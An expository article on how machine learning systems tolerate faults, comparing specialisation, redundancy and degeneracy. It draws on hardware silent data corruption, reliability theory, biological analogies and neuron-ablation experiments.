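# Specialisation, robustness and fault tolerance in machine learning systems

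## Specialisation, redundancy and the ways a learning system can fail

A machine learning system is a computer system whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. Large systems have many parts. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, computes its answers from millions or billions of stored numbers (its parameters, or weights), and companies train the biggest models on thousands of processors at once. With so many parts, some will go wrong during use. Fault tolerance is the ability to keep working correctly when they do.

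People disagree about what happens to that ability as a system's parts specialise. Specialisation here means the degree to which a part does one job that other parts cannot do. On one view, it makes systems brittle almost by definition, because nothing can take over when a specialised part fails. Optimisation makes this worse by removing spare capacity that seems wasteful until something breaks. As an example of the trade-off, Alderson and Doyle (2010) note in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* that a system that uses as few resources as possible may be unreliable when components fail. Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Complexity and robustness*, had already described highly structured systems in biology and engineering as "robust yet fragile".

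The opposite view is that surplus size can help a system tolerate faults. Trained networks tend to have far more parameters than their task needs, and *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* (2019) credits this surplus with some inherent tolerance to lost nodes and connections. Alderson and Doyle argue that a system usually needs only a small fraction of its complexity to work under ideal conditions, and that most of the rest is there to keep it working when conditions are bad.

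Alderson and Doyle therefore support both sides of the question without contradicting themselves. In their account, mechanisms that protect against one disturbance regularly create a weakness to another. The answer depends on which parts have specialised and what kind of damage they suffer.

### From a faulty chip to a wrong answer

Reliability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error, typically a defect in some part of the system.

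Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a fault that made some intact files go missing. Meta stored files in compressed form, and its software computed each file's size before decompressing it and skipped the file if the size was zero. Engineers eventually traced the problem to one core, number 59, of one machine's processor. The core computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power 53 as 0 instead of 156, though it correctly returned 142 for 1.1 to the power 52.

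The fault was the defect in core 59, which lay dormant for most inputs and became active for a few. The error was a zero where a file size should have been. The software handled a size of zero as its programmers intended, so the file never reached the database, and the failure came when the query system reported lost data. These labels depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. The miscalculated power was already a failure of the chip, but it was an external fault for the software running on it.

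Many hardware faults do not lead to silent errors like Core 59's. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) adopts the Open Compute Project's four classes of fault outcome: benign (the output is unaffected), corrected, detected but unrecoverable, and silent data corruption, in which the hardware returns a wrong result and raises no alarm. Core 59 belongs in the last class. Error-correcting codes, the extra bits that let memory repair small errors, could not have caught its fault. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) explains that these codes do not cover mistakes that arise during computation. Meta (2025) puts the rate of silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices.

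Whether an error becomes a failure depends partly on luck, because the system may overwrite the bad value or never use it. It also depends on redundancy, which means having more capacity or more copies than a fault-free system would need. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish redundancy that engineers add on purpose from unintentional redundancy, and remark that it is hard to build a system with none. The optimistic view of large networks amounts to a claim that training leaves behind a lot of unintentional redundancy.

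### The parts of a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer first applies its attention heads, which work in parallel and bring in information from earlier tokens. One head might carry a person's name forward to a later pronoun. Then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), built from simple units called neurons, processes each vector separately.

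Each step adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector is a running total, called the residual stream, of what all the layers so far have contributed. Deleting one head therefore removes one term from the sum, and the later layers still receive the rest. In an ablation, researchers delete a component in this way, or overwrite its output with zeros or an average value, and see what changes.

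After the last layer the model turns the vector into a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. To measure how well a model predicts, damaged or not, researchers often use perplexity. They run it over a real text of N tokens, note the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next, and compute

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N tokens ).

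A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Because perplexity is an average over the test text, a model can completely lose a narrow skill that the text seldom requires while its perplexity rises only slightly.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single MLP in some or all of its layers with many MLPs, called experts, and a router. The router is a small trained function that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, perhaps two out of sixty-four. The layer then combines their outputs. This lets a model have many more parameters than it uses on any one token. The name "expert" is a little misleading, because the model routes each token separately at each MoE layer, and nothing in the design forces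 an expert to specialise in a subject that a person would recognise.

Errors can spread through a language model much as they did in the chain from core 59. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) describe what happens when a single bit flips from 0 to 1 or the reverse. One component receives a wrong number, later components compute with it, and the error passes through the layers to the token scores. If the software always picks the top-scoring token and the right one still ranks first, the output at that step is unchanged. If another token wins, it becomes part of the input for everything that follows and can change the rest of the answer. An error can also take effect later, because the model saves intermediate results from the prompt for reuse, and a corrupted one can affect tokens much further on.

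Reported failure rates depend on how researchers define failure. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts any token that differs from the fault-free output as silent corruption. That includes harmless synonyms, so a corruption rate measured this way can be well above the rate at which users get wrong answers.

### Robust to what?

Alderson and Doyle define a property of a system as robust if it stays the same under a given set of disturbances. Calling a model robust without specifying the property and the disturbances is therefore not very informative. A model may stay accurate when it loses neurons but not when someone corrupts a few of its weights, or it may withstand both and still do badly on an unfamiliar style of input.

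*Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) warns against confusing fault tolerance with robustness to noisy inputs. Suppose a clinic runs an X-ray classifier on three machines and takes the majority answer. If one machine starts returning nonsense, the system tolerates the fault because the other two outvote it. But if a new scanner produces slightly blurred images that the classifier misreads, voting doesn't help, because all three machines run the same model and make the same mistakes. A second clinic has a model trained on blurred images but runs it on only one machine. The model reads the new scanner's images correctly, but if the machine fails, the clinic has no working classifier.

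*Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025) defines graceful degradation as a gradual fall in performance as failures accumulate. It contrasts this with traditional fault-tolerant systems, which work fully up to some threshold of failures and then stop. The three voting machines are of the traditional type, since their vote is unaffected by one faulty machine but can be wrong with two. A network that loses a little accuracy with each batch of neurons removed degrades gracefully, but it is not fault tolerant in the strict sense because its performance falls from the first loss. *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* covers both cases with a number, ε, which is zero for complete fault tolerance and greater than zero where the designer accepts some decline.

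Full tolerance is not the better of the two in every respect. As Avižienis and colleagues point out, a system that masks every fault can also hide the loss of its spares. Its operators may not learn that the protection is gone until the next fault causes a failure.

### Three things called self-repair

The phrase "self-repair" covers processes that have little in common beyond the result.

Interpretability researchers, who study what the internal parts of trained networks do, use "self-repair" to describe what happens when they ablate a component, such as an attention head, and components in later layers change their output, making up for some of the loss. This happens within a single forward pass (one run of the input through the layers), without changing any weights or restoring the ablated component.

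Recovery through further training takes much longer and does change the weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce the model's prediction error, and later steps may undo the damage from an earlier one or add to it. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that some hardware errors fade over later clean steps while others leave a lasting deviation, and that the errors with the biggest immediate effect were often not the ones that lasted. Meta, writing from experience with its own clusters, considers such resilience inadequate in most realistic cases.

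The last process is replacement or restart, which happens outside the model. Surrounding software detects a problem, engineers or scripts take the faulty machine out of service, and training resumes on healthy machines from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. Altenbernd and colleagues tested a milder version that recomputes only the latest training step. Both methods depend on detecting the fault, and Meta warns that a restarted job will eventually fail too if nobody identifies the faulty machine.

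Whether a restart counts as self-repair depends on which system is meant. Avižienis and colleagues list "self-repair" as a synonym for fault tolerance and reserve "maintenance" for work that needs an outside agent, but they add that a repair crew and the system it repairs can together form a larger fault-tolerant system. A training cluster with automatic restarts may therefore repair itself while the model inside it does not, so evidence of self-repair in one is not evidence of it in the other.

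### Spares and substitutes

Two boats make the next distinction, in an example from Tieri, Grignolio and colleagues (2010), in *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*. One has two engines. The other has sails and oars. The first boat is redundant in the classical engineering sense, with identical parts for the same job. The second shows what biologists call degeneracy, which Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. (The word carries no suggestion of decay.)

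Degenerate parts can generally stand in for one another only partly, as oars do for sails on a long crossing. But a flat calm leaves the oars working, whereas bad fuel can stop both engines together. Engineers call the failure of redundant parts from a shared cause a common-cause failure. On the Ariane 5 rocket's first flight, a software fault crashed the main flight computer, and control passed to a backup that, as Alderson and Doyle recount, had crashed moments before for the same reason. Copies of one trained model can also fail together, as the clinic with three machines found.

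Degenerate parts are also more widely useful as spares than identical ones. In *Networked buffering*, Whitacre and Bender (2010) imagine workers who can each do two tasks. If the pairs of tasks overlap, a surplus of workers at task X can relieve a shortage at task Z even if nobody can do both. One worker moves from X to Y, which frees another to move from Y to Z. This doesn't work if the workers are divided into groups that have identical skills within each group and no tasks in common between groups, because a surplus in one group can't relieve a shortage in another.

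Specialisation comes in degrees, and a part's usual job is weak evidence of what it could do if other parts failed. Modularity, meaning division into parts with dense connections inside and few between, is also weak evidence that each part has its own function. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) studied a small network with two densely wired halves, each of which received its own handwritten digit. Even when the wiring looked modular, the halves showed little division of labour unless the connections between them were extremely sparse. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) also cautions that separating modules in the architecture does not guarantee them meaningful roles.

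### Where parts specialise, and how tightly they connect

*Neural network task specialization via domain constraining* (2025) finds specialisation at scales from the single neuron to a society of agents. A neuron may respond to one feature of text and little else. An expert in a mixture-of-experts layer may receive mainly one type of token. A whole model may serve one field, such as radiology. In a parallel training job, each machine may hold a different slice of the model. In a team of agents (language models that use tools and exchange messages), one may plan, another may write code and a third may check it.

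Replacement works differently at each scale. Machines in a cluster are specialised only by what they store, so an ordinary spare can take over once it has loaded what the lost machine held. A neuron has no such spare, so its contribution survives its loss only if something already in the network can supply it. A planning agent is easy to replace with another copy of the same model, but until someone does so, it may be a single point of failure, meaning that its loss alone brings down the whole system.

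"Complexity" also covers more than one property. Alderson and Doyle list the number and variety of components separately from the complexity of their interconnections, and for fault tolerance the interconnections often matter more. Coupling is the degree to which one part needs others to be working, or in step with it, in order to proceed. The same thousand machines can be coupled loosely or tightly. If each runs a full copy of a model and answers its own users, the service loses a thousandth of its capacity when one machine fails. If they all work on a single synchronous training job, in which every machine must finish a step before any can begin the next, one failure can halt them all.

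## What theory says about reliability, redundancy and specialisation

Suppose a job consists of eight simultaneous tasks, and each unit working on it fails with probability 0.05, independently of the others. With eight specialists, one per task, the job succeeds only if all eight work, which has probability 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. With two identical specialists per task, sixteen units in total, a task fails only if both of its specialists fail, which has probability 0.0025. The job then succeeds with probability 0.9975⁸, or about 0.98.

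Now let every unit do any of the tasks. Ten such generalists can lose any two of their number and still finish the job, so they succeed with probability

0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ + 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸ = 0.99,

where the terms cover zero, one and two failures.

| Arrangement | Units | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Eight specialists, no spares | 8 | 0.66 |
| Eight specialists, twins for two of them | 10 | 0.73 |
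| Eight specialists, twins for all | 16 | 0.98 |
| Generalists, any eight suffice | 10 | 0.99 |

Ten generalists do slightly better than sixteen specialists because a spare generalist can replace any unit that fails, while a spare specialist can cover only one task. A specialised system cannot pool its spares, so it needs many more of them for the same protection.

The example favours generalists, though, because it assumes that they do each task as well as a specialist would. If they are slower, and the job needs ten of them instead of eight, twelve give a success rate of 0.98, which still compares well with sixteen specialists. If they instead fail twice as often, ten give only 0.93. The example also assumes that something notices every failure and reassigns the spares perfectly. If the pool needs a dispatcher to do this, the dispatcher is a single point of failure. If it fails with probability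 0.05, like everything else, the pool's success rate drops to 0.94. The most important assumption is probably that units fail independently, since one cause can disable several at once.

### Voting, and causes that copies share

Voting avoids the need to find out which unit has failed. Three copies compute the same yes-or-no answer and the system takes the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong when exactly two copies are wrong or all three are:

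3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If three copies of a component each err independently with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.05 this is about 0.007, roughly one seventh of a single copy's error rate. The vote helps only if p is below one half. With p = 0.6, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time, more often than a single copy.

To allow for common-cause failure, suppose that with probability c something makes all three copies wrong together, and that otherwise each is wrong independently with probability q. The majority is then wrong with probability

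c + (1 − c)(3q² − 2q³).

If each copy's overall error rate stays at 0.05 and a tenth of those errors come from the shared cause, the majority is wrong with probability 0.011. If half do, the probability is 0.027, and the sevenfold improvement shrinks to less than twofold. Adding more copies reduces only the second term, so the error rate cannot fall below c.

Shared causes matter even more when the copies are reliable. If each copy has an error rate of 0.001 and errors are independent, voting reduces the rate to about 0.000003. If a tenth of the errors are shared, the rate is about 0.0001, over thirty times higher. The usual remedy is diversity, as in the boat with both sails and oars. The formula doesn't determine how much diversity lowers c for a set of AI models, so that has to be measured.

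### Reliable computation from unreliable gates

The analysis so far assumes a perfect vote-counter, but no real component is perfect. In 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a computer could be reliable if every part of it was unreliable, including the parts that correct errors. He considered circuits of logic gates, each of which computes a simple yes-or-no function of its inputs but gives the opposite answer with a small probability ε. Errors could accumulate from layer to layer until the output is no better than a coin toss.

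Von Neumann showed that a circuit can be reliable even if its components are not. Tan, Ho and Chuang (2024), in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, summarise his construction as two alternating steps. The circuit carries several copies of each value. One step reduces errors among the copies, for example by majority vote, and the other computes with the copies while keeping errors few enough to be corrected in the next step.

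The cleaning step explains why there is a threshold. Let a be the probability that each input to a noisy majority gate is wrong. The output is wrong if the vote goes wrong and the gate works, or if the vote goes right and the gate flips it. Together these give an output error of

a′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3a² − 2a³).

An input error of one half, a coin toss, always gives an output error of one half. A signal slightly better than a coin toss improves in the next layer only if the slope of the formula at one half, 1.5 × (1 − 2ε), is greater than 1, which requires ε to be below 1/6. Mozeika, Saad and Raymond (2009), in *Computing with Noise*, followed the process layer by layer. A circuit can preserve one bit through any number of layers when ε is below 1/6, but the bit decays exponentially into noise when ε is higher.

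With ε = 0.05, for instance, the error rate settles at about 5.9% however deep the circuit is, and most of that error comes from the last gate. With ε = 0.2, each layer of voters removes at least a tenth of the right answer's remaining advantage over the wrong one, so adding more layers of correction makes the output less reliable.

Computing is harder than preserving a bit, so the thresholds for it can be lower. According to Tan and colleagues, von Neumann's analysis of majority voting combined with NAND gates (two-input gates that can be combined to build any logic circuit) worked up to an ε of about 0.0073. Evans and Pippenger later raised the figure to about 0.089 for formulas made only of NAND gates, and Hajek and Weller reached 1/6 with three-input gates. Tan and colleagues reached 1/6 with two-input gates by letting each wire carry a third value that signals an error. This is nearly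 double the NAND threshold, which illustrates how much easier it is to handle a detected error than an undetected one.

Below the threshold, the construction can imitate N perfect gates with an overall error probability of at most δ, and the number of faulty gates it needs per original gate grows only as the logarithm of N/δ. If δ is one in a thousand, going from a million original gates to a billion raises that number by about a third.

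Von Neumann's result bears directly on the idea that complexity makes systems fragile, because his circuit can grow as large as one likes and stay reliable. This holds even though the spares are not pooled. Each bundle of copies serves one place in the circuit, as each twin served one specialist. But the proof assumes that gates fail independently. A design flaw that affects a whole bundle is a common cause of failure, and a vote inside that bundle cannot remove it.

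### From gates to neurons

Artificial neurons output continuous values, and small random errors in these are harder to remove than flipped bits. Averaging N noisy copies of a value reduces the noise only by a factor of √N, so making it a thousand times smaller takes a million copies. Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022) avoided this limit in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* by using a code based on grid cells, which are brain cells that fire in a regular lattice pattern as an animal moves.

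The code stores a number by its position within several repeating cycles. With cycles of length 3, 5 and 7, the number 11 becomes the remainders 2, 1 and 4, while 12 becomes 0, 2 and 5. Neighbouring numbers therefore have very different codes. If the network only needs the numbers from 0 to 14, any two remainders identify the number and the third is a check. The actual code uses continuous positions within each cycle. To read a number back, the decoder adds up how well each candidate fits all the noisy positions. The contributions reinforce one another for the right candidate and tend to cancel for the others.

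Zlokapa and colleagues proved that a network built this way can compute with arbitrarily low error if the noise in each neuron and the failure rate of its connections are both below certain thresholds. The number of neurons again grows only slightly faster than the size of the computation. The number of cycles grows logarithmically with the required reliability but exponentially with the variance of the noise. With ten cycles and 3,000 repetitions of each, their simulated gate tolerated noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 and a connection failure rate of about 0.7. They estimated that both figures are about 0.5 in real neurons.

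This is an existence proof, in which Zlokapa and colleagues chose the weights and activation functions to implement the code. They leave open whether the brain computes this way. Nothing in ordinary training specifically pushes a network towards such a code.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, instead asked what one can guarantee about a network whatever its training. Take a network with one layer of neurons, each with an output between 0 and 1, and suppose that a crashed neuron outputs 0. Let ε now stand for the largest error the user can accept, ε′ for the error of the intact network, and w for the largest weight connecting any neuron to the output. The network is then certain to tolerate the crash of any set of neurons up to

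(ε − ε′) / w

in number. If the user accepts an error of 0.10, the intact network achieves 0.04 and the largest weight is 0.01, any six neurons can crash. If the largest weight is 0.06, the guarantee covers only one.

A network with the minimum number of neurons for its task cannot tolerate any crashes. To be robust, a network must be more accurate than its task requires, and a crash uses up more of this spare accuracy when the network depends heavily on the lost neuron. This is about as close as this kind of theory comes to a direct statement about specialisation. The formula describes the worst case, in which the most important neurons crash on the inputs where they matter most, so a typical random loss may do far less damage. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also show that a single faulty neuron can ruin the output of any network if it can send arbitrarily large values instead of falling silent.

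### Fitting a system to the hazards it expects

The theories so far are about how much damage of a given kind a system can survive. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle studied what happens when a designer tunes a system to one pattern of damage and a different pattern occurs.

The model is a forest on a square grid, 32 by 32 cells in the examples. Each cell holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one cell, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees after the spark. If the trees stand at random, denser planting raises the yield only up to a critical density. Past that point, most trees belong to one connected cluster, so a single spark can burn nearly all of them.

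A planner who knows where sparks tend to land can do much better. Carlson and Doyle started with an empty grid and added trees one at a time, always in the cell that gave the highest expected yield. This produced a dense forest divided by firebreaks into compact blocks, with a yield above 0.9. The blocks were smaller where sparks were more common. The expected fires were much smaller than in a random forest of the same density.

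The tuned forest has weaknesses that a randomly planted forest lacks. A single tree planted by mistake in a firebreak lets fire through to the next block, while a misplaced tree in a randomly planted forest changes almost nothing. The tuned forest also depends on sparks landing where the planner expected. When Carlson and Doyle spread sparks evenly over a layout optimised for one concentrated pattern, large fires became more frequent than small ones, because the big blocks had been safe only while sparks rarely reached them. As a remedy, they describe planting less densely than the optimum and accepting a lower yield.

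In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) let grids compete under mutation and selection. The fittest grids developed the same sort of barriers without a planner.

Either a system's layout or its individual parts can be specialised. In the forest, the layout is specialised to a hazard, but the trees are interchangeable. *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* models something closer to specialisation of parts. As the immune system ages, its limited population of cells gradually shifts from uncommitted cells to memory cells tuned to past infections. The system gets better at fighting common infections and worse at fighting rare ones. In the model, this results from overspecialisation rather than a build-up of defects.

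Carlson and Doyle stress that the forest model does not realistically represent any particular system. It shows that efficient tuning can create this kind of fragility, but does not estimate how much of this fragility a trained network has.

### Protection that lets the parts decay

Protection against failure can also make the protected parts less reliable. If a designer stores data on two disks that fail independently, each with probability 0.05, the chance of losing both copies is 0.0025. A designer who would accept 0.01 can instead buy cheaper disks that each fail with probability 0.10. The pair is still more reliable than one of the better disks, but if someone later removes the second disk, the failure rate will be 0.10, twice that of a single better disk.

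Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist, calls this the paradox of robustness. His 2007 paper, *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution*, models a cell receptor that has to tell the right molecule from wrong ones. Evolution can improve the receptor, which lowers fitness in other ways, or lengthen a delay that filters out false signals. When Frank increased the harm from false signals and kept the delay fixed, the receptor evolved to discriminate much better. When both could change, the delay grew longer and the receptor discriminated less well than it did with a fixed delay, although the whole system was fitter.

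Frank describes two routes to such decay. Natural selection may favour a part that uses fewer resources because the better part's benefit no longer justifies the extra resources it needs, or harmful mutations may accumulate because they matter less. He expects the first effect to be stronger in most cases. Either way, the system comes to depend on its protection and cannot easily lose it. It then gains new layers of protection and becomes more complex.

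The logic is convincing, but there is little direct evidence for it. In *Robustness and complexity*, Frank (2023) acknowledges that compelling biological examples are hard to find, because one would have to trace a protective mechanism from its origin and then observe other parts decay. His best example comes from engineering, where arrays of inexpensive disks with redundant data replaced single high-quality disks. He also suggests a parallel between densely wired genomes and deep neural networks, which he treats as speculative.

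Von Neumann's result limits how much decay in its parts a system can tolerate. Once their error rates exceed the threshold of the system's correction scheme, adding more layers of the same protection no longer helps. Operators might get little warning, because a well-protected system can appear to work normally until its parts' error rates are close to that threshold.

### Overlap instead of duplication

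Whitacre and Bender are more optimistic about complexity, because degenerate parts, which differ in structure but can do some of the same jobs, can relieve one another along a chain. One part can take over work from an overloaded part and pass some of its own work to a third, as the workers with overlapping skills did in their example.

In the opening example of sixteen units, the way skills overlap can greatly affect reliability. Suppose each unit can do two of the eight tasks, one at a time, each task has four units able to do it, and each unit fails with probability 0.05. In a redundant layout, the units form four groups of four, and everyone in a group has the same two skills. The job then fails about once in 520 attempts. In a degenerate layout, the tasks are arranged in a ring, and each pair of neighbouring tasks has two units that can do both. The number of units and the number of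 skills are the same, but the job fails only about once in 18,000 attempts. Both figures again assume independent failures and perfect reassignment.

Whitacre and Bender (2009), in *Degeneracy*, simulated a system with the same dimensions, in which sixteen proteins contributed to eight traits and each protein could serve up to two. They deleted genes and checked whether the system could keep its fitness to within 5%. At the start, degenerate systems survived 38% of single deletions and redundant ones survived 30%. Over a long search, the degenerate systems tolerated about 660 distinct combinations of deletions, compared with 280 for the redundant ones. These gains are much smaller than in the ring of tasks, probably because the simulated systems began with hardly any slack, with demand for each trait equal to what the intact system supplied.

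In a follow-up, Whitacre and Bender allowed only the direct substitutes for a lost protein to respond. The degenerate systems lost their advantage, which is good evidence that the advantage came from the chains.

Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, builds on this to argue more broadly that a system often has to add new kinds of parts to withstand new kinds of disturbance, so robustness and complexity can grow together. He contrasts this with ordinary engineering, where planners give each part a single job and remove overlaps so that cause and effect are easy to follow. By that account, degeneracy makes a system harder to understand and control because its parts overlap.

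These arguments conflict with highly optimised tolerance over whether robustness is a fixed quantity that a system can only move from one disturbance to another. Whitacre and Bender deny that it is, and they question the trade-off between robustness and efficiency. In their simulations, robustness to deletions improved with no change in total capacity. However, they tested only deletions and small changes in demand, and the model's proteins always reassigned themselves correctly. A supporter of Carlson and Doyle would look for the new fragility in the reassignment mechanism, or in a fault that spreads along the same chains as the help. Whitacre concedes that new parts can bring new vulnerabilities, and he proposes degeneracy as the mechanism behind the link between robustness and complexity that highly optimised tolerance describes, so the disagreement is narrower than it first looks.

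Frank differs from Whitacre and Bender mainly in considering what happens over time. Whitacre and Bender measure how much damage a system can absorb when its overlaps are new, while Frank asks how evolution later acts on that spare capacity. Whitacre and Bender also sketch a process similar to the one Frank describes. If a gene can cover for several others, those others can lose functions without noticeable effect, and the covering gene then becomes indispensable. The overlap has become a dependency, and a test that removed the gene would make it look like a specialist.

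Evolution does not always favour redundancy either. In *Redundancy, antiredundancy, and the robustness of genomes*, Krakauer and Plotkin (2002) observe that redundancy is common in organisms with small populations and low mutation rates, while organisms with large populations and high mutation rates are sometimes hypersensitive to mutation instead.

### Does regeneration decline as animals become more complex?

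People who expect complex AI systems to be bad at self-repair sometimes point out that a flatworm can regrow its whole body from a fragment, while a human cannot regrow an arm. Comparative reviews find a similar pattern, and *The “Stars and Stripes” Metaphor for Animal Regeneration* reports that regenerative ability falls as the complexity of bodies and tissues rises. *Senescence-induced cellular reprogramming drives cnidarian whole-body regeneration* suggests that this is because regrowth requires cells to change their roles, and cells that do this freely may disrupt complex structures or turn cancerous.

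Exceptions make it hard to state a simple rule about which animals can regenerate. Some colonial sea squirts, fairly close relatives of the vertebrates, can regrow a complete adult in under two weeks from a fragment of blood vessel containing a few hundred cells. Nematode worms are simple but cannot regenerate. Alibardi (2024), in *Regeneration Abilities among Extant Animals Depend on Their Evolutionary History*, attributes this inability to their fixed number of body cells, and suggests that many other animals lost the ability to regenerate when their ancestors moved onto land.

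Flatworms vary a lot in their ability to regenerate. According to *Evolutionary dynamics of whole-body regeneration across planarian flatworms*, their ancestor was most likely poor at regrowing its head, with some lineages gaining the ability later. Among the descendants of those lineages, it probably strengthened and weakened repeatedly. Complexity can hardly explain differences between animals with such similar body plans. *Enduring questions in regenerative biology and the search for answers* still lists the uneven distribution of regeneration across animals as an unsolved problem, partly because questions about such distantly related animals are hard to settle by experiment.

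Even a firm biological rule would be hard to apply to machine learning. Nearly every cell in an animal contains the whole genome, so a small fragment can hold the instructions for the entire body, but a neuron in a trained network has no such copy of the whole network. A computing cluster that reloads a model from a checkpoint is a closer match, although the checkpoint is stored outside the damaged part.

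Animals and networks also differ in what they are selected for. Animals' ancestors survived partly by coping with injury. Standard training rewards a network for accuracy with all its parts working, so it puts no direct pressure on the network to keep working when parts fail. Some methods do apply such pressure. Dropout, for example, switches off random neurons during training, and El Mhamdi and Guerraoui mention it as a way to prepare a network for later failures.

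## Removing neurons, layers and single weights from trained networks

A neural network may contain a "grandmother cell", a unit so critical that its loss cripples the whole computation. *The Devil and the Network* (Biswas and Venkatesh, 1990) noted that, for this reason, the "folk theorem" that neural networks naturally tolerate damage cannot hold in general. Many researchers had long believed it because brains lose neurons all the time with no obvious effect, and artificial networks also spread their work over many simple units.

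The early experiments gave mixed results. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* reviews several of them. Mozer removed units without harming performance, and Tai found that one kind of network tolerated losses of up to 40%. Segee and Carter found that tolerance varied with the training algorithm and even the network's initial state. Nijhuis concluded that designers had to use suitable training to make networks fault tolerant.

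Piuri (2001), in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks to sort patterns into six classes, then introduced faults. One faulty connection made little difference, but one faulty neuron caused many wrong classifications, especially in networks barely large enough for the task. Extra neurons often helped, though the error rose again in some of the largest networks. Retraining the damaged network removed almost all of the effect of a faulty connection, but only part of the effect of a faulty neuron. Piuri concluded that designers must add redundancy at the critical points.

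He asked whether networks could mask faults completely, which is a strict standard. The results rule out natural fault tolerance in that sense, but they leave open whether larger networks degrade gracefully.

### Are selective neurons more important?

If specialisation makes a network brittle, losing a specialised neuron should do more harm than losing an ordinary one. To test this in an image classifier, researchers need a measure of specialisation. A common one is class selectivity. Let μ_max be a neuron's average activity for the class of image that excites it most, and μ_rest its average activity for all other classes. Then

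selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

A neuron with an average activity of 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. A neuron that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. The measure is imperfect because a neuron that carries a little information about every class also gets a low score.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, set the activity of individual neurons to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. Selective neurons were no more important than others. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from losing it was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended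 to matter less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers.

Morcos and colleagues also removed neurons cumulatively, in random order, to see how heavily a network relied on "single directions", meaning individual neurons or particular combinations of them. Networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks with the same design, trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that did best on new images also withstood the removal of neurons better than the five that did worst.

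The proposed explanation is that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a neuron removed at random is more likely to be one the network depends on. If so, good training makes networks somewhat tolerant of losing neurons as a by-product, which supports the optimistic view of large networks.

Networks trained with dropout tolerated the loss of neurons up to the fraction switched off during training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels deteriorated quickly. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network can withstand dropout by making just enough copies of a piece of information to survive the expected losses. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activity during training, worked better than dropout, making networks less selective and more tolerant of ablation.

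In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) ranked neurons by selectivity and removed them in groups. Selectivity was again a poor guide to importance across a whole network, but within a single layer the more selective neurons tended to matter more, at least in networks with the most common type of neuron. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears when the groups are combined. Selectivity tends to rise from early layers to late ones, so comparing neurons across layers partly measures their depth.

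Measuring only overall accuracy can also miss the effect of removing a specialised neuron. Amjad and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and others, who removed the ten neurons in one layer that were most informative about a given class. The network's chance of detecting that class fell by more than 40% on average, although such ablations had little effect on accuracy over all classes.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

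In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out two inherent limitations of single-neuron ablation. If several neurons carry the same information, removing any one of them has little effect, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the information is unimportant. Ablation also tests a network that developed with the neuron in place, so it cannot show whether the network needed to develop such a neuron.

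Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. Normally, training minimises a measure of prediction error. They minimised

prediction error − α × average selectivity,

where α is a number that the experimenter sets. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

Networks did surprisingly well with less selective neurons. In one trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. In one trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only 2%. Raising selectivity above its natural level lowered every network's accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the selectivity had merely moved from individual neurons to combinations of neurons, and found that most of it had disappeared.

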